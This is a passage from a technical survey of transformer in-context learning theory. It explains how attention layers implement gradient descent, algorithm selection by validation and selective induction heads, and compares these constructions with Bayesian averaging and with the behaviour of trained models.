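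The construction needs one head per step and no feed-forward layer, whereas Akyürek and colleagues, working at the same time, chained several layers for a single step. The construction is not unique, because doubling the value matrix and halving the key matrix, for instance, leaves the output unchanged. This matters when comparing these matrices with the weights of a trained model, as von Oswald and colleagues went on to do.

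### Storing the weights in every token

Bai and colleagues store the weight vector $w$ explicitly in every token, using $d$ coordinates of working space, where $d$ is the dimension of the inputs. All tokens start with $w = 0$. One attention layer then replaces $w$ with $w - \eta \nabla \hat{L}_N(w)$ in every token at once.

The layer reuses the two ReLU heads that measured the absolute error in the previous section, with the residual $r_j = w \cdot x_j - y_j$ and its negative as scores. Adding the two outputs gave $|r_j|$. Subtracting them gives the residual itself, sign included:

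$$r_j = \max(r_j, 0) - \max(-r_j, 0).$$

The value vectors contain a multiple of the input instead of the constant 1. The value is $-\eta x_j$ in the first head and $+\eta x_j$ in the second, and both heads write to the slot for $w$. Together they add $-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_j r_j x_j$ to $w$. The layer leaves out the query token and corrects the divisor as before.

Both heads contribute to the second step of the example. At $w = 1.8$ the residuals are −0.2, −1.4 and 0.4. The first head responds only to the third demonstration, where the prediction is too high, and moves $w$ by $-0.2 \times (0.4 \times 3)/3 = -0.08$. The second head responds to the other two and moves $w$ by $0.2 \times (0.2 \times 1 + 1.4 \times 2)/3 = 0.2$. The new slope is 1.92, the same as with the label updates.

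Only the query's prediction counts, but all $N + 1$ tokens store a copy of $w$ because the last layer uses the copies to compute that prediction. The prediction $w \cdot x_{\text{query}}$ is a product of two variable quantities, so only attention can compute it exactly. In the last layer, two heads use $x_{\text{query}}$ as the query vector and each token's copy of $w$ as a key. All the copies are identical, so averaging the $N + 1$ products returns $w \cdot x_{\text{query}}$ exactly. Averaging identical copies also works for ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to keep the weights small. A third head averages the copies of $w$, multiplied by $-\eta\lambda$, and so shrinks the weights a little at each step.

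### Other losses

Storing $w$ takes more room than updating labels, but it extends to other losses. For a loss $\ell(s, y)$ of a prediction $s$ and a label $y$, the gradient of the empirical risk is

$$\nabla \hat{L}_N(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \partial_s \ell(w \cdot x_i,\, y_i)\; x_i,$$

where $\partial_s \ell$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. This is still a mean of a number times an input. For squared loss the number is the residual. For logistic loss, with labels 0 and 1, it is the predicted probability minus the label.

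Label updates fail here because the difference between label and prediction no longer determines the gradient. The derivative of the logistic loss is −0.27 for a demonstration with $s = 1$ and label 1, but 0.5 for one with $s = 0$ and label 0, although the difference is zero in both cases. With $w$ in its own slot, the prediction and the label remain separate, and $M$ heads can average any function of the two that is a sum of $M$ ReLUs. Bai and colleagues therefore require such a sum to approximate the derivative of the loss to within some $\varepsilon$, but they don't require this for the loss itself.

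Squared error was harder to average than absolute error in the previous section, but its gradient is easier to compute, and two heads can do it exactly. The derivative of the absolute error jumps from −1 to 1 where the residual changes sign, and no finite sum of ReLUs can reproduce that jump, because such a sum is continuous.

### The gradient does not require the risk

These layers lower the empirical risk without computing it. If the inputs stay 1, 2 and 3 but the labels change from 2, 5 and 5 to 3, 6 and 4, the empirical risk at every slope changes, but the means of $x_i^2$ and $x_i y_i$ do not. The gradient for squared loss depends on the data only through these two means, so starting from $w = 0$, the layers produce the same slopes as before, 1.8 and then 1.92, and the same predictions for every query.

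At a slope of 1.8, the risk, measured as mean squared error, is 0.72 with the original labels and 3.05 with the new ones. A transformer that only descends the gradient gives the same answer in both cases, with no sign that the second fit is much worse. Another head could compute the risk from the information in the tokens, and some tasks require this, but gradient descent does not. So evidence that a transformer runs gradient descent on its prompt is not evidence that it estimates how good the resulting predictor is.

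### How errors build up over the layers

When a sum of ReLUs only approximates the derivative, each layer's step is slightly wrong. Each demonstration contributes an error of at most $\varepsilon$ times the length of its input, so if no input is longer than $B_x$, the averaged step is off by at most $\eta \varepsilon B_x$. Later layers might magnify errors from earlier ones.

For convex losses they don't, provided the step size is small enough. Let $w$ be the exact weight vector and $\hat{w}$ the transformer's version, with gradients $g$ and $\hat{g}$, and take an exact step from each. The squared distance between the two results is

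$$\|\hat{w} - w\|^2 - 2\eta\,(\hat{w} - w)\cdot(\hat{g} - g) + \eta^2\|\hat{g} - g\|^2 \;\le\; \|\hat{w} - w\|^2 - \eta\left(\frac{2}{\beta} - \eta\right)\|\hat{g} - g\|^2,$$

where $\beta$ is the largest curvature of the empirical risk. The inequality uses a standard property of smooth convex functions, namely that $(\hat{w} - w)\cdot(\hat{g} - g)$ is at least $\|\hat{g} - g\|^2/\beta$. If $\eta \le 2/\beta$, the subtracted term is never negative, so an exact step cannot push two points apart.

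Each layer can then add only its own error, so after $L$ steps the weights are off by at most $L\eta\varepsilon B_x$ and the prediction by at most $L\eta\varepsilon B_x^2$. Bai and colleagues need $L + 1$ layers because an extra layer multiplies $w$ by the query's input. They also assume that the best weight vector has length at most $B_w/2$ and the accumulated error stays below $B_w/2$. These assumptions keep all the weights inside the ball of radius $B_w$, where the ReLU approximation holds.

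The linear bound often overestimates the error. In the running example the curvature is $14/3$, so a step of size 0.2 multiplies an existing error by $1 - 0.2 \times 14/3 = 1/15$. An error of 0.15 in one layer shrinks to 0.01 in the next. An error keeps its full size only in directions where the risk is flat.

The argument fails without convexity, because a gradient step moves nearby points apart where the risk curves downwards. If each step increases their distance by 10%, then after 50 steps the errors can add up to 1,164 times the error of a single layer, compared with 50 times in the convex case. Bai and colleagues face this problem with a transformer that trains a small two-layer neural network inside the forward pass. Two transformer layers are still enough to approximate one gradient step closely, but the guarantee that many such steps stay close to exact gradient descent is much weaker,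 because the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

### Layers and heads for three methods

The number of layers depends on how many steps gradient descent needs, and that depends on the shape of the risk. Suppose the risk has curvature 10 in one direction and 1 in another. A step size of 0.1 settles the steep direction at once, but removes only a tenth of the remaining error in the shallow one. The ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature is the condition number $\kappa$, here 10. (With one-dimensional inputs, as in the running example, there is only one direction and $\kappa = 1$, which is why a single step did so well.)

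Bai and colleagues work out sizes for three standard methods. In the table, $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed in the final result, $B_x$ and $B_w$ bound the inputs and weights, and $\beta$ is again the largest curvature.

| Method | Layers | Heads per layer | Feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | $\lceil 2\kappa \ln(B_x B_w / 2\varepsilon) \rceil + 1$ | At most 3 | None |
| Logistic regression | Proportional to $\kappa \ln(1/\varepsilon)$ for small $\varepsilon$ | Up to about $1/\varepsilon^2$, times constants and logarithms | None |
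| Lasso | $\lceil \beta B_w^2 / \varepsilon \rceil + 1$ | At most 2 | One per layer, with width proportional to $d$ |

Ridge regression needs few heads because two of them compute the gradient exactly. With $\kappa = 10$ and $B_x B_w = 10$, the formula gives 126 layers for an error of 0.01 and 172 for an error of 0.001, so reducing the error tenfold takes 46 more layers. These layer counts are sufficient but not necessary. Still, a transformer with 12 layers, like the one that Garg and colleagues trained, can take only 11 steps in this design, which at $\kappa = 10$ would leave about 31% of the initial error in the shallowest direction. Methods such as Newton's need far fewer steps.

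Logistic regression takes a similarly modest number of layers but many more heads, because the derivative of its loss is a smooth curve. To make the optimisation error as small as the sampling error, Bai and colleagues let the number of heads grow with $d^3 N$, up to logarithmic factors. For 20-dimensional inputs and 40 demonstrations, $d^3 N$ is already 320,000.

Lasso needs feed-forward layers as well as attention. It adds a penalty $\lambda \|w\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the weights multiplied by $\lambda$, which tends to set many weights exactly to zero. Plain gradient descent works poorly here because the penalty has a kink at zero. The usual remedy is proximal gradient descent, which takes a gradient step on the squared error and then moves every weight towards zero by $\eta\lambda$, stopping at zero. With $\eta\lambda = 0.1$, the weights 0.5 and −0.03 become 0.4 and 0.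 Attention heads compute the gradient step by averaging over the demonstrations. A feed-forward layer then shrinks the weights, which it can do exactly because the operation is piecewise linear and uses only the numbers inside one token.

Lasso also needs the most layers. Its risk can be flat in some directions, and the general bound on the error then shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of steps. With $\beta B_w^2 = 10$, the formula gives 1,001 layers for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 10,001 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$. Here $\varepsilon$ measures how far the penalised risk is above its minimum, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for ridge regression. A sharper analysis shows that most of these layers are unnecessary when the inputs are Gaussian and the true weight vector has few nonzero entries.

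Adding layers eventually stops helping, because they bring $w$ closer to the minimiser of the empirical risk, which is itself only an estimate. For least squares on well-behaved data with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the population risk of that minimiser exceeds the best possible by an amount of order $d\sigma^2/N$. A transformer whose depth grows as $\kappa \log(\kappa N/\sigma)$ already matches this rate, up to logarithmic factors. More depth reduces only the remaining gap between $w$ and the empirical minimiser, which by then contributes little to the total error.

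### When each position averages only over earlier examples

In both constructions, every token attends to the whole prompt. With a causal mask and a prediction at every position, the $i$-th prediction can use only the $i - 1$ demonstrations before it. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2023) adapts the gradient step to this setting. Each input position has its own weight vector $w_i$, and the layers run a separate regression at every position in parallel.

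The tokens alternate between inputs and labels, and the first layer brings the two together with a head that copies instead of averaging. The score of position $\ell$ for position $k$ is

$$k\left(1 - (k - \ell - 1)^2\right),$$

which equals $k$ for the position just before $k$ and is zero or negative for all others. After the ReLU and division by $k$, the preceding token has a weight of exactly 1. Each label token thereby receives a copy of its input. Von Oswald and colleagues give a similar copying head that works with either linear or softmax attention.

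From then on, three heads per layer carry out the update

$$w_i \;\leftarrow\; w_i - \eta_i \nabla \hat{L}_{i-1}(w_i), \qquad \eta_i = \frac{i-1}{2i-1}\,\eta,$$

where $\hat{L}_{i-1}$ is the empirical risk over the first $i - 1$ demonstrations, with a ridge penalty if desired. The odd-looking step size comes from the divisor. At the $i$-th input, a head has $2i - 1$ tokens to average over, but these contain only $i - 1$ complete demonstrations. After the copying layer, each earlier input also appears twice, in its own token and in that of its label. The heads take half of the prediction from each copy and subtract the label at the second, so the halves add up to one full residual.

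The table shows the result of applying one such layer to the running example, starting from zero and without a penalty. The base step size is $\eta = 7/15$, which makes the step at the query 0.2.

| Input | Earlier demonstrations | Gradient at zero | Step size | New slope | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 0.156 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 2 | −6 | 0.187 | 1.12 | 3.36 |
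| 4 (query) | 3 | −9 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 7.2 |

The step size rises from $\eta/3$ at the second input towards $\eta/2$ later on, a small enough change that one value of $\eta$ works at all positions. Guo and colleagues prove that $\lceil 3\kappa \ln(B_x B_w/2\varepsilon)\rceil + 2$ layers bring every prediction to within $\varepsilon$ of ridge regression on the preceding demonstrations. The formula closely resembles the one for the unmasked case, but the coefficient of $\kappa$ is 3 instead of 2.

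The bigger difference is in $\kappa$. Early positions have fewer demonstrations than dimensions, so their empirical risk is flat in some directions, and only the ridge penalty adds curvature there. The guarantee therefore uses $\kappa = 1 + B_x^2/\lambda$, which is finite only with a penalty. For inputs with $B_x^2 = 20$ and a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, $\kappa$ is 201. With $B_x B_w = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ as before, the formula gives 3,750 layers. Later positions have plenty of demonstrations and could use far fewer layers, but all positions pass through the same stack.

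### Functions that are not linear

Linear rules on the raw input are a narrow class of predictors, and the simplest way to extend it is to transform the inputs first. Von Oswald and colleagues show that if a feed-forward layer turns $x_i$ into features $m(x_i)$, the next attention layer can take a gradient step on the squared error of $W m(x_i)$. Guo and colleagues divide the computation in the same way in the causal setting, with lower layers that compute a fixed neural network's features and upper layers that fit a linear rule to them. In both cases the transformer's weights fix the feature map, so it must suit the tasks in advance.

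Ching, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers*, drop the assumption that a fixed set of features fits the whole function. They suppose only that the function is smooth to a known degree $\alpha$, and their transformer fits a polynomial in the neighbourhood of the query. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_h(x_i - x_{\text{query}})\,\big(y_i - w \cdot p(x_i - x_{\text{query}})\big)^2,$$

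where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $p$ lists the powers and products of the coordinates up to a fixed degree. The kernel $K_h$ is a weight that falls to zero at distance $h$ from the query. At the query itself every term of the polynomial vanishes except the constant, so the prediction is the first entry of $w$. The gradient is again a mean of residual times input, except that the inputs are now polynomial features and nearby demonstrations count for more.

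Increasing the distance $h$ widens the window, which reduces the noise by averaging more demonstrations, but the function also changes more across the window. In two dimensions with $\alpha = 1$ and 10,000 demonstrations, the best width is about 0.1. The window then holds on the order of 100 demonstrations, so noise contributes a squared error of order 1/100. The function can change by about 0.1 within the window, which contributes another 1/100. In general, the excess risk falls as $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, and no method can achieve a faster rate over all functions of smoothness $\alpha$.

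The construction uses one linear attention head per layer. Three layers compute each demonstration's position relative to the query and the square root of its kernel weight. A number of layers proportional to $\log n$ then builds the polynomial features, and a similar number runs gradient descent. Gradient descent needs so few steps because, with high probability, the curvatures of the weighted risk stay between two fixed positive bounds as $n$ grows. Each step therefore removes at least a fixed fraction of the error, so a number of steps proportional to $\log n$ reduces it to the order of $1/n$.

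Ching and colleagues improve on earlier work mainly by using a smaller transformer, whose number of parameters is proportional to $\log n$. In the two-dimensional case with $\alpha = 1$, the two earlier constructions they compare it with need parameter counts proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ and $n$. Because their transformer is smaller, it also needs fewer training prompts, about $\sqrt{n}$ times logarithmic factors in this case, compared with $n^{3/2}$ and $n^2$. Linear attention is not essential, since two ReLU heads can reproduce one linear head exactly, and softmax layers can approximate it with extra depth.

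The guarantee covers any transformer of the right size whose training loss is close enough to the minimum. Ching and colleagues don't address whether ordinary training gets that close. They trained a 12-layer linear-attention transformer on random smooth functions of three variables, with 15 to 35 demonstrations per prompt. Its excess risk fell with $n$ much as a local cubic fit's did, but was lower throughout. The cubic fit used only the prompt, whereas the transformer had trained on functions from the same random source and could use what they had in common. Its lower risk suggests that it was doing something other than the local polynomial fit in the proof.

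## Can a transformer estimate which of several predictors has the lowest risk?

A gradient step improves one predictor without measuring its risk, but a transformer has to compare risks to choose between several predictors. In ridge regression, for example, the best penalty strength $\lambda$ depends on how noisy the labels are. A transformer that does not know the noise level could fit the demonstrations with several values of $\lambda$ and keep the fit with the lowest risk.

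The loss on the fitted demonstrations is no use for this comparison because it understates the risk on new inputs. Least squares minimises this loss, so the transformer would always choose $\lambda = 0$, however noisy the labels. With 40 demonstrations, 20-dimensional Gaussian inputs and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the mean squared error of least squares averages $0.5\sigma^2$ on the fitted demonstrations and about $2.05\sigma^2$ on new ones.

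### Validation inside the forward pass

Statisticians usually deal with this by holding out some data, and Bai and colleagues construct a transformer that does the same. It splits the demonstrations into a training part and a validation part. Its earlier layers fit $K$ predictors $f_1, \dots, f_K$ to the training part in parallel and write the $K$ predictions for each input into that input's token. Three more layers then choose among the predictors.

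The first layer's attention heads are the loss heads described earlier. They compute each predictor's validation loss $\hat{L}_{\text{val}}(f_k)$, which is its average loss over the $N_{\text{val}}$ validation demonstrations. The predictors were not fitted to these demonstrations, so this average is an unbiased estimate of the predictor's population risk.

A feed-forward network in the same layer compares every loss with all the others:

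$$c_k = \sum_{l \neq k} \max\big(\hat{L}_{\text{val}}(f_k) - \hat{L}_{\text{val}}(f_l),\, 0\big).$$

The best predictor has $c_k = 0$. For any other predictor, $c_k$ is at least its gap to the best, because that gap is one of the terms in the sum that defines $c_k$. The second layer needs only its feed-forward network, which computes $u_k = \max(1 - c_k/\gamma, 0)$ for a tolerance $\gamma$ fixed in advance. The best predictor gets $u_k = 1$, and any predictor that is worse by $\gamma$ or more gets 0.

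The last layer blends the surviving predictors with the weights

$$\omega_k = \max(1 - u_1 - \dots - u_{k-1},\, 0) - \max(1 - u_1 - \dots - u_k,\, 0).$$

In effect, it goes down the list and gives each predictor a weight of $u_k$ until the total reaches 1. The total always reaches 1 because the best predictor alone has $u_k = 1$. Attention heads then compute the blended prediction $\sum_k \omega_k f_k(x)$.

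Suppose the validation part is the dataset $(1, 2)$, $(2, 5)$, $(3, 5)$, and the candidates are $2x$ and $x$. Their mean absolute errors are 2/3 and 2. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the candidate $x$ has $c = 4/3$, so $u = 0$. Only $2x$ remains, and it predicts 8 for a query with input 4.

The next table adds a third candidate, $2.2x$, at the top of the list.

| Candidate | Mean absolute error | $c_k$ | $u_k$ | Weight $\omega_k$ |
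|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.2x$ | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| $2x$ | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| $x$ | 2.00 | 2.53 | 0 | 0 |

The prediction is now 8.59. The second-best predictor gets most of the weight only because it comes first in the list. If $2x$ came first, it would get all the weight. So the construction reliably removes bad predictors, but its weights do not rank the good ones.

The construction takes at most $(M+3)K$ heads per layer, where $M$ is the number of ReLU terms in the loss, and feed-forward networks with at most $K^2 + K + 1$ units. The $K^2$ term comes from comparing every pair of predictors. For ten predictors and the absolute error, that is 50 heads and 111 units. When ReLUs can only approximate the loss, Bai and colleagues approximate it to within $\gamma/3$ and tighten the tolerance in the selection to $\gamma/3$, so every selected predictor is still within $\gamma$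 of the best.

### How good the choice is

Let $\Delta$ be the largest gap between validation loss and population risk among the $K$ predictors. If the risk is convex, the blended predictor $\hat{f}$ satisfies

$$L(\hat{f}) \;\le\; \min_k L(f_k) + 2\Delta + \gamma.$$

A surviving predictor's population risk is at most $\Delta$ above its validation loss. That loss is at most $\gamma$ above the validation loss of the lowest-risk predictor, which is at most $\Delta$ above that predictor's risk. By convexity, the risk of a blend is at most the highest risk among its members.

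Bai and colleagues print this bound with $\Delta$ instead of $2\Delta$, which is slightly too strong. Suppose two predictors have risks 0.50 and 0.69, and validation estimates these as 0.60 and 0.59. Both estimates are off by 0.1, but with a small $\gamma$ the transformer picks the second predictor, whose risk is 0.19 higher than the first's. The missing factor of 2 does not affect the rates they derive from the bound.

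Hoeffding's inequality limits $\Delta$. Applied to all $K$ predictors at once, for losses between 0 and $B$, it gives

$$\Delta \le B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2N_{\text{val}}}} \quad \text{with probability at least } 1 - \delta.$$

With $B = 1$ and 100 validation demonstrations, the bound that holds with 95% probability is 0.14 for one predictor, 0.17 for ten and 0.20 for a hundred. Extra predictors therefore add little to the statistical error, although they make the transformer larger. Halving the error takes four times as many validation demonstrations, which cannot also be used to fit the predictors.

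### Regression with an unknown noise level

This trade-off determines the result in Bai and colleagues' main application. Each prompt is a linear regression problem with its own weight vector, drawn from a Gaussian with variance $1/d$ per coordinate, and its own noise level, one of $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_K$. If the noise level were known to be $\sigma_k$, the Bayes-optimal predictor, which has the lowest expected error over the distribution of tasks, would be ridge regression with $\lambda_k = d\sigma_k^2/N$. With $d = 20$ dimensions and $N = 40$ demonstrations, $\lambda_k$ is 0.005 at a noise level of 0.1 and 0.125 at 0.5.

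The transformer runs all $K$ ridge regressions in parallel, using gradient descent as before, and validates the results with squared error. It needs a number of heads proportional to $K$, a number of layers proportional to $\log N$, and enough space in every token for $K$ weight vectors.

Holding back $N_{\text{val}}$ demonstrations raises the risk of each fit by an amount of order $N_{\text{val}}/N$. The validation error is of order $\sqrt{\log K / N_{\text{val}}}$. The two match when $N_{\text{val}}$ is about $N^{2/3}(\log K)^{1/3}$, and the risk then exceeds that of the Bayes-optimal predictor by an amount of order

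$$\left(\frac{\log K}{N}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The bound holds at each noise level, not just on average over them. It also applies when $N$ and $d$ grow together, where even the best predictor keeps making sizeable errors.

The convergence is slow, though. With four noise levels and 1,000 demonstrations, the formula gives about 110 held-back demonstrations and an excess risk of around 0.11, ignoring constants. With 40 demonstrations, the excess risk is 0.33. A predictor that always answers 0 has an excess risk of at most 0.5 on the same scale, so the theorem guarantees very little for prompts of that length.

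### Testing the labels first

Sometimes a transformer can tell which method to use before fitting anything. The label test described earlier, which averages a function with narrow peaks at 0 and 1, lets Bai and colleagues' transformer choose between logistic regression and least squares. Two more heads convert the average into a switch $s$, which is 0 when the average is at most 1/2 and 1 when the average is 1. The transformer runs both regressions and outputs

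$$s\,\hat{y}_{\text{logistic}} + (1 - s)\,\hat{y}_{\text{least squares}}.$$

The switch is always right on binary labels. It fails on continuous labels only if at least half of them fall near 0 or 1, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially with $N$. If the peaks are narrow enough to contain at most a quarter of the labels on average, this probability is below $e^{-N/8}$ by Hoeffding's inequality, or 0.7% for 40 demonstrations.

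Unlike validation, this test needs no held-out examples and can run before any predictor is fitted. But it does not estimate risk, and it works only when a simple statistic separates the tasks. For example, it would treat a regression problem whose labels all happened to be 0 or 1 as classification.

Bai and colleagues also build a transformer that tests whether the linear signal is strong enough to predict from. One layer computes the mean of $y_i x_i$, the same average that determines the first gradient step. The next layer squares the length of this mean, and a third compares the result with two thresholds. If the signal is weak, the transformer outputs 0 and a flag marking this as an abstention. Given enough demonstrations, the guarantee covers strong and weak signals, but not those in between.

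### What trained transformers did

Bai and colleagues trained transformers on mixtures of tasks with 20-dimensional inputs to see whether training produces this kind of selection. One, a 12-layer model with normalised ReLU attention, was trained on four noise levels from 0.1 to 1, with 20 demonstrations per prompt. At noise levels of 0.1 and 0.5, it performed almost as well as the best ridge regression for each. Another, a standard GPT-2-style model, was trained on only those two levels and made a prediction after every demonstration up to the fortieth. At every position, it nearly matched the ridge regression suited to each noise level. After 20 demonstrations, it also did better across the two tasks than ridge regression with any single value of $\lambda$.

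Transformers trained on one noise level did well at that level and worse at the other, so the mixed model had not learned a single compromise for both. Likewise, one model trained on a mixture of regression and classification matched least squares on regression and logistic regression on classification.

These experiments measured the models' behaviour, and nobody looked inside the models for a validation circuit. Bai and colleagues conclude only that the model must be selecting algorithms "to some extent".

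The results fit the literal construction rather badly. In 20 dimensions with noise of 0.1, a standard large-dimension approximation gives the best ridge fit a squared error, excluding noise, of about 0.10 with 20 demonstrations and 0.28 with 15. A model that held back five of its 20 demonstrations for validation would therefore have nearly three times the error of ridge regression on all 20. The trained model came close to ridge regression on all the demonstrations it received. If it validates at all, it must refit afterwards or reuse its data in some other way.

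Bayesian weighting would account for the same behaviour more simply. The exact Bayes-optimal predictor for mixed noise levels is

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(k \mid D)\,\hat{y}_k, \qquad p(k \mid D) \propto p(k)\, p(D \mid k),$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations and $\hat{y}_k$ is the prediction of ridge regression with penalty $\lambda_k$, fitted to all of them. The marginal likelihood $p(D \mid k)$ is the probability of the labels at noise level $\sigma_k$, averaged over all weight vectors. It equals the product of the probabilities that the $k$-th model assigns to each label given only the earlier demonstrations. Every demonstration thus serves first as a test and then as training data, so the comparison avoids the bias of the training loss without holding anything back.

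*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) gives this type of explanation for transformers trained on Markov chains, which are random sequences where each token's probabilities depend on the previous $s$ tokens. The number $s$ is the chain's order. A higher-order chain can fit a sequence at least as well as a simpler one, so fit alone never favours the simpler chain. But the log marginal likelihood is approximately a fit term minus a complexity penalty proportional to $V^s$, where $V$ is the number of possible tokens. With three possible tokens, the penalty for order 3 is nine times the penalty for order 1.

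*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* also gives direct evidence that trained transformers behave like the Bayesian mixture. In its experiments, a transformer trained on several families of regression tasks closely tracked the exact mixture predictor. With enough demonstrations, it approached an ideal predictor that is given the right family in advance. Even in the hardest version, which mixed linear regression with regression on two kinds of nonlinear features, the error fell rapidly over the first few demonstrations.

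But a transformer that agrees with the Bayesian predictor may still be using validation. Bai and colleagues' bound implies that their construction's predictions approach the exact Bayesian ones as $N$ grows, so the two mechanisms give nearly the same answers on long prompts. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) criticises work on constructions for not testing whether a model's choice between hypothesis classes is quantitatively Bayesian. It proposes measuring how closely the model's implicit weight on each class follows the posterior, using synthetic tasks where the posterior is known.

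### A selection circuit that researchers have looked at

*Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) provides evidence about the mechanism itself for a simpler selection problem. The paper studies small softmax transformers trained on sequences in which each token depends on only one earlier token, $k$ places back. The lag $k$ varies between sequences, but the matrix $P$ of transition probabilities stays the same. To predict the next token, the model must infer the lag from the sequence.

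Each candidate lag is a predictor that the model can test on each past token. The model learns $P$ and the set of possible lags in training rather than fitting them to the prompt, so it doesn't need a validation split.

D'Angelo and colleagues construct a solution with three attention layers and no feed-forward networks. In the first layer, token $i$ attends to the tokens at the candidate lags, with the logarithm of the transition probability as the score. Softmax undoes the logarithm and normalises, which gives the attention weights

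$$\tilde{p}_{i,k} = \frac{P(X_{i-k} \to X_i)}{\sum_{l} P(X_{i-l} \to X_i)}.$$

This is the share of the credit for token $i$ that goes to lag $k$. The positional part of the value vectors records these shares in the token.

The second layer averages the shares over the sequence. Each share is stored in the slot for the earlier token's position, so the share of lag 2 at token 10 and the share of lag 1 at token 9 both go into slot 8. A single average over all tokens would combine shares of different lags. For $K$ consecutive lags, the construction therefore uses $K$ heads, each averaging over every $K$-th token.

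The third layer uses the averages as scores. For a sequence of length $T$ with a largest candidate lag of $\hat{k}$, the attention weight on the token that lag $k$ points to is

$$\tilde{w}_k = \frac{\exp\!\Big(\frac{\beta}{T - \hat{k}}\sum_{i=\hat{k}+1}^{T} \tilde{p}_{i,k}\Big)}{\sum_m \exp\!\Big(\frac{\beta}{T - \hat{k}}\sum_{i=\hat{k}+1}^{T} \tilde{p}_{i,m}\Big)},$$

where $\beta$ sets how sharply the head selects. The head copies the token at the chosen lag, and the output matrix turns it into probabilities for the next token. D'Angelo and colleagues call this circuit a selective induction head. (An ordinary induction head also copies from earlier in the text, but by a fixed rule.)

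### How this differs from Bayesian averaging

Bayesian averaging would instead weight each lag by the probability of the whole sequence:

$$w_k \propto \prod_{i=\hat{k}+1}^{T} P(X_{i-k} \to X_i) = \exp\!\Big(-\sum_{i=\hat{k}+1}^{T} -\log P(X_{i-k} \to X_i)\Big).$$

$-\log P$ is the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for predicted probabilities. Bayesian weights are a softmax of the negative empirical risks, each multiplied by the number of transitions. The transformer's score is a normalised probability, not a loss, so it also depends on how well the other lags explain the same token.

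For example, each letter in a chain of As and Bs might repeat the one $k$ places earlier with probability 0.9, where the lag $k$ is either 1 or 2. In the sequence A B A B A B, the last four letters all match the letter two places back and differ from the one just before. Lag 2 therefore gives each of these letters probability 0.9 and lag 1 gives each 0.1, so their average scores are 0.9 and 0.1. If both lags were equally likely at the start, the Bayesian odds on lag 2 are now $9^4$, or 6,561 to 1.

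If the pattern continues for four more letters, the Bayesian odds rise to 43 million to 1. The average scores stay at 0.9 and 0.1, and the transformer's odds stay at $e^{0.8\beta}$, because an average doesn't reflect the amount of evidence behind it. The average scores are also less sensitive to a single impossible transition, which permanently reduces a lag's Bayesian weight to zero but lowers its average score over 100 transitions by at most 0.01.

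The trained models had a large $\beta$, so they put nearly all their attention on the lag with the highest average. If the true lag has the highest expected score, this agrees with maximum likelihood, which picks the single lag that makes the sequence most probable. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that the true lag has the highest expected score for two lags and in a few other special cases. For the general case they rely on simulations with 12 lags and 1,000 random transition matrices, in which this was always true.

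### How closely the trained models match

D'Angelo and colleagues trained the models on sequences of 128 tokens, with five possible tokens. They measured accuracy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and true probabilities, which is zero when the two agree. The hand-built transformer matched maximum likelihood, and trained three-layer models matched the hand-built one. Both results held for lags 1 to 3, lags 1 to 5, and the non-consecutive set 1, 3 and 4. With only two candidate lags, the trained models came closer to Bayesian averaging than to maximum likelihood on short sequences.

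In models trained on lags 3, 5 and 7, the attention maps of the first and third layers were also nearly identical to the construction's. The middle layer's map had a similar but not identical diagonal pattern, probably because there are many ways to average the shares without mixing them. When the middle layer had one head, trained models did better than the one-head construction, and D'Angelo and colleagues could not work out how.

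Depth matters as expected from the construction. For lags 1 to 3, two-layer models failed with all four combinations of one or three heads per layer, and adding layers beyond the third didn't help. For five lags, adding heads to the middle layer improved accuracy up to five heads, after which it levelled off. These training results don't prove that two layers can never be enough.

The attention maps are much better evidence of a mechanism than matching predictions, because they show which tokens the model averages over and when it selects a lag. But this evidence is still a comparison of patterns. A more direct test would be to alter the stored averages in a trained model and check whether its choice of lag changes accordingly.

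### The score as the gradient of a risk

The averaged score is closely connected to a loss. In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) study a version of the task in which the lag can change at every token. Each sequence has hidden weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m$, and each token's lag is $g$ with probability $\lambda_g$. (These weights are unrelated to the ridge penalty.) The model has to estimate the weights from the sequence.

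The empirical risk of a set of weights under the logarithmic loss is

$$\hat{L}(\lambda) = -\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{T} \log \sum_{g=1}^{m} \lambda_g\, P(X_{i-g} \to X_i).$$

At equal weights, $\lambda_g = 1/m$, the derivative of the empirical risk with respect to $\lambda_g$ is $-m$ times the average of $\tilde{p}_{i,g}$. The second layer computes this average, so it computes the negative gradient of the risk up to the constant factor $m$. In the two-letter example, the gradient is −1.8 for lag 2 and −0.2 for lag 1.

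Applying a softmax to these averages is one step of mirror descent, a variant of gradient descent that multiplies each weight by an exponential of its negative gradient and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. D'Angelo and Flammarion construct a three-layer transformer, with one head per layer, that performs this step. The predictions and attention patterns of trained models closely match those of this construction.

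They also prove that, with a suitable step size, the result agrees to first order with the Bayesian estimate when the sequence contains little evidence. The two differ more on longer sequences. A few more steps of mirror descent remove most of the difference, but running it to convergence gives the maximum likelihood weights, which predict worse than the Bayesian ones.

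## Does training find the averaging solution?

Experiments and theorems both show that a single layer of linear attention trained on linear regression learns to perform one step of gradient descent, as long as the tasks average to zero and some technical conditions hold.

### A trained layer next to one gradient step

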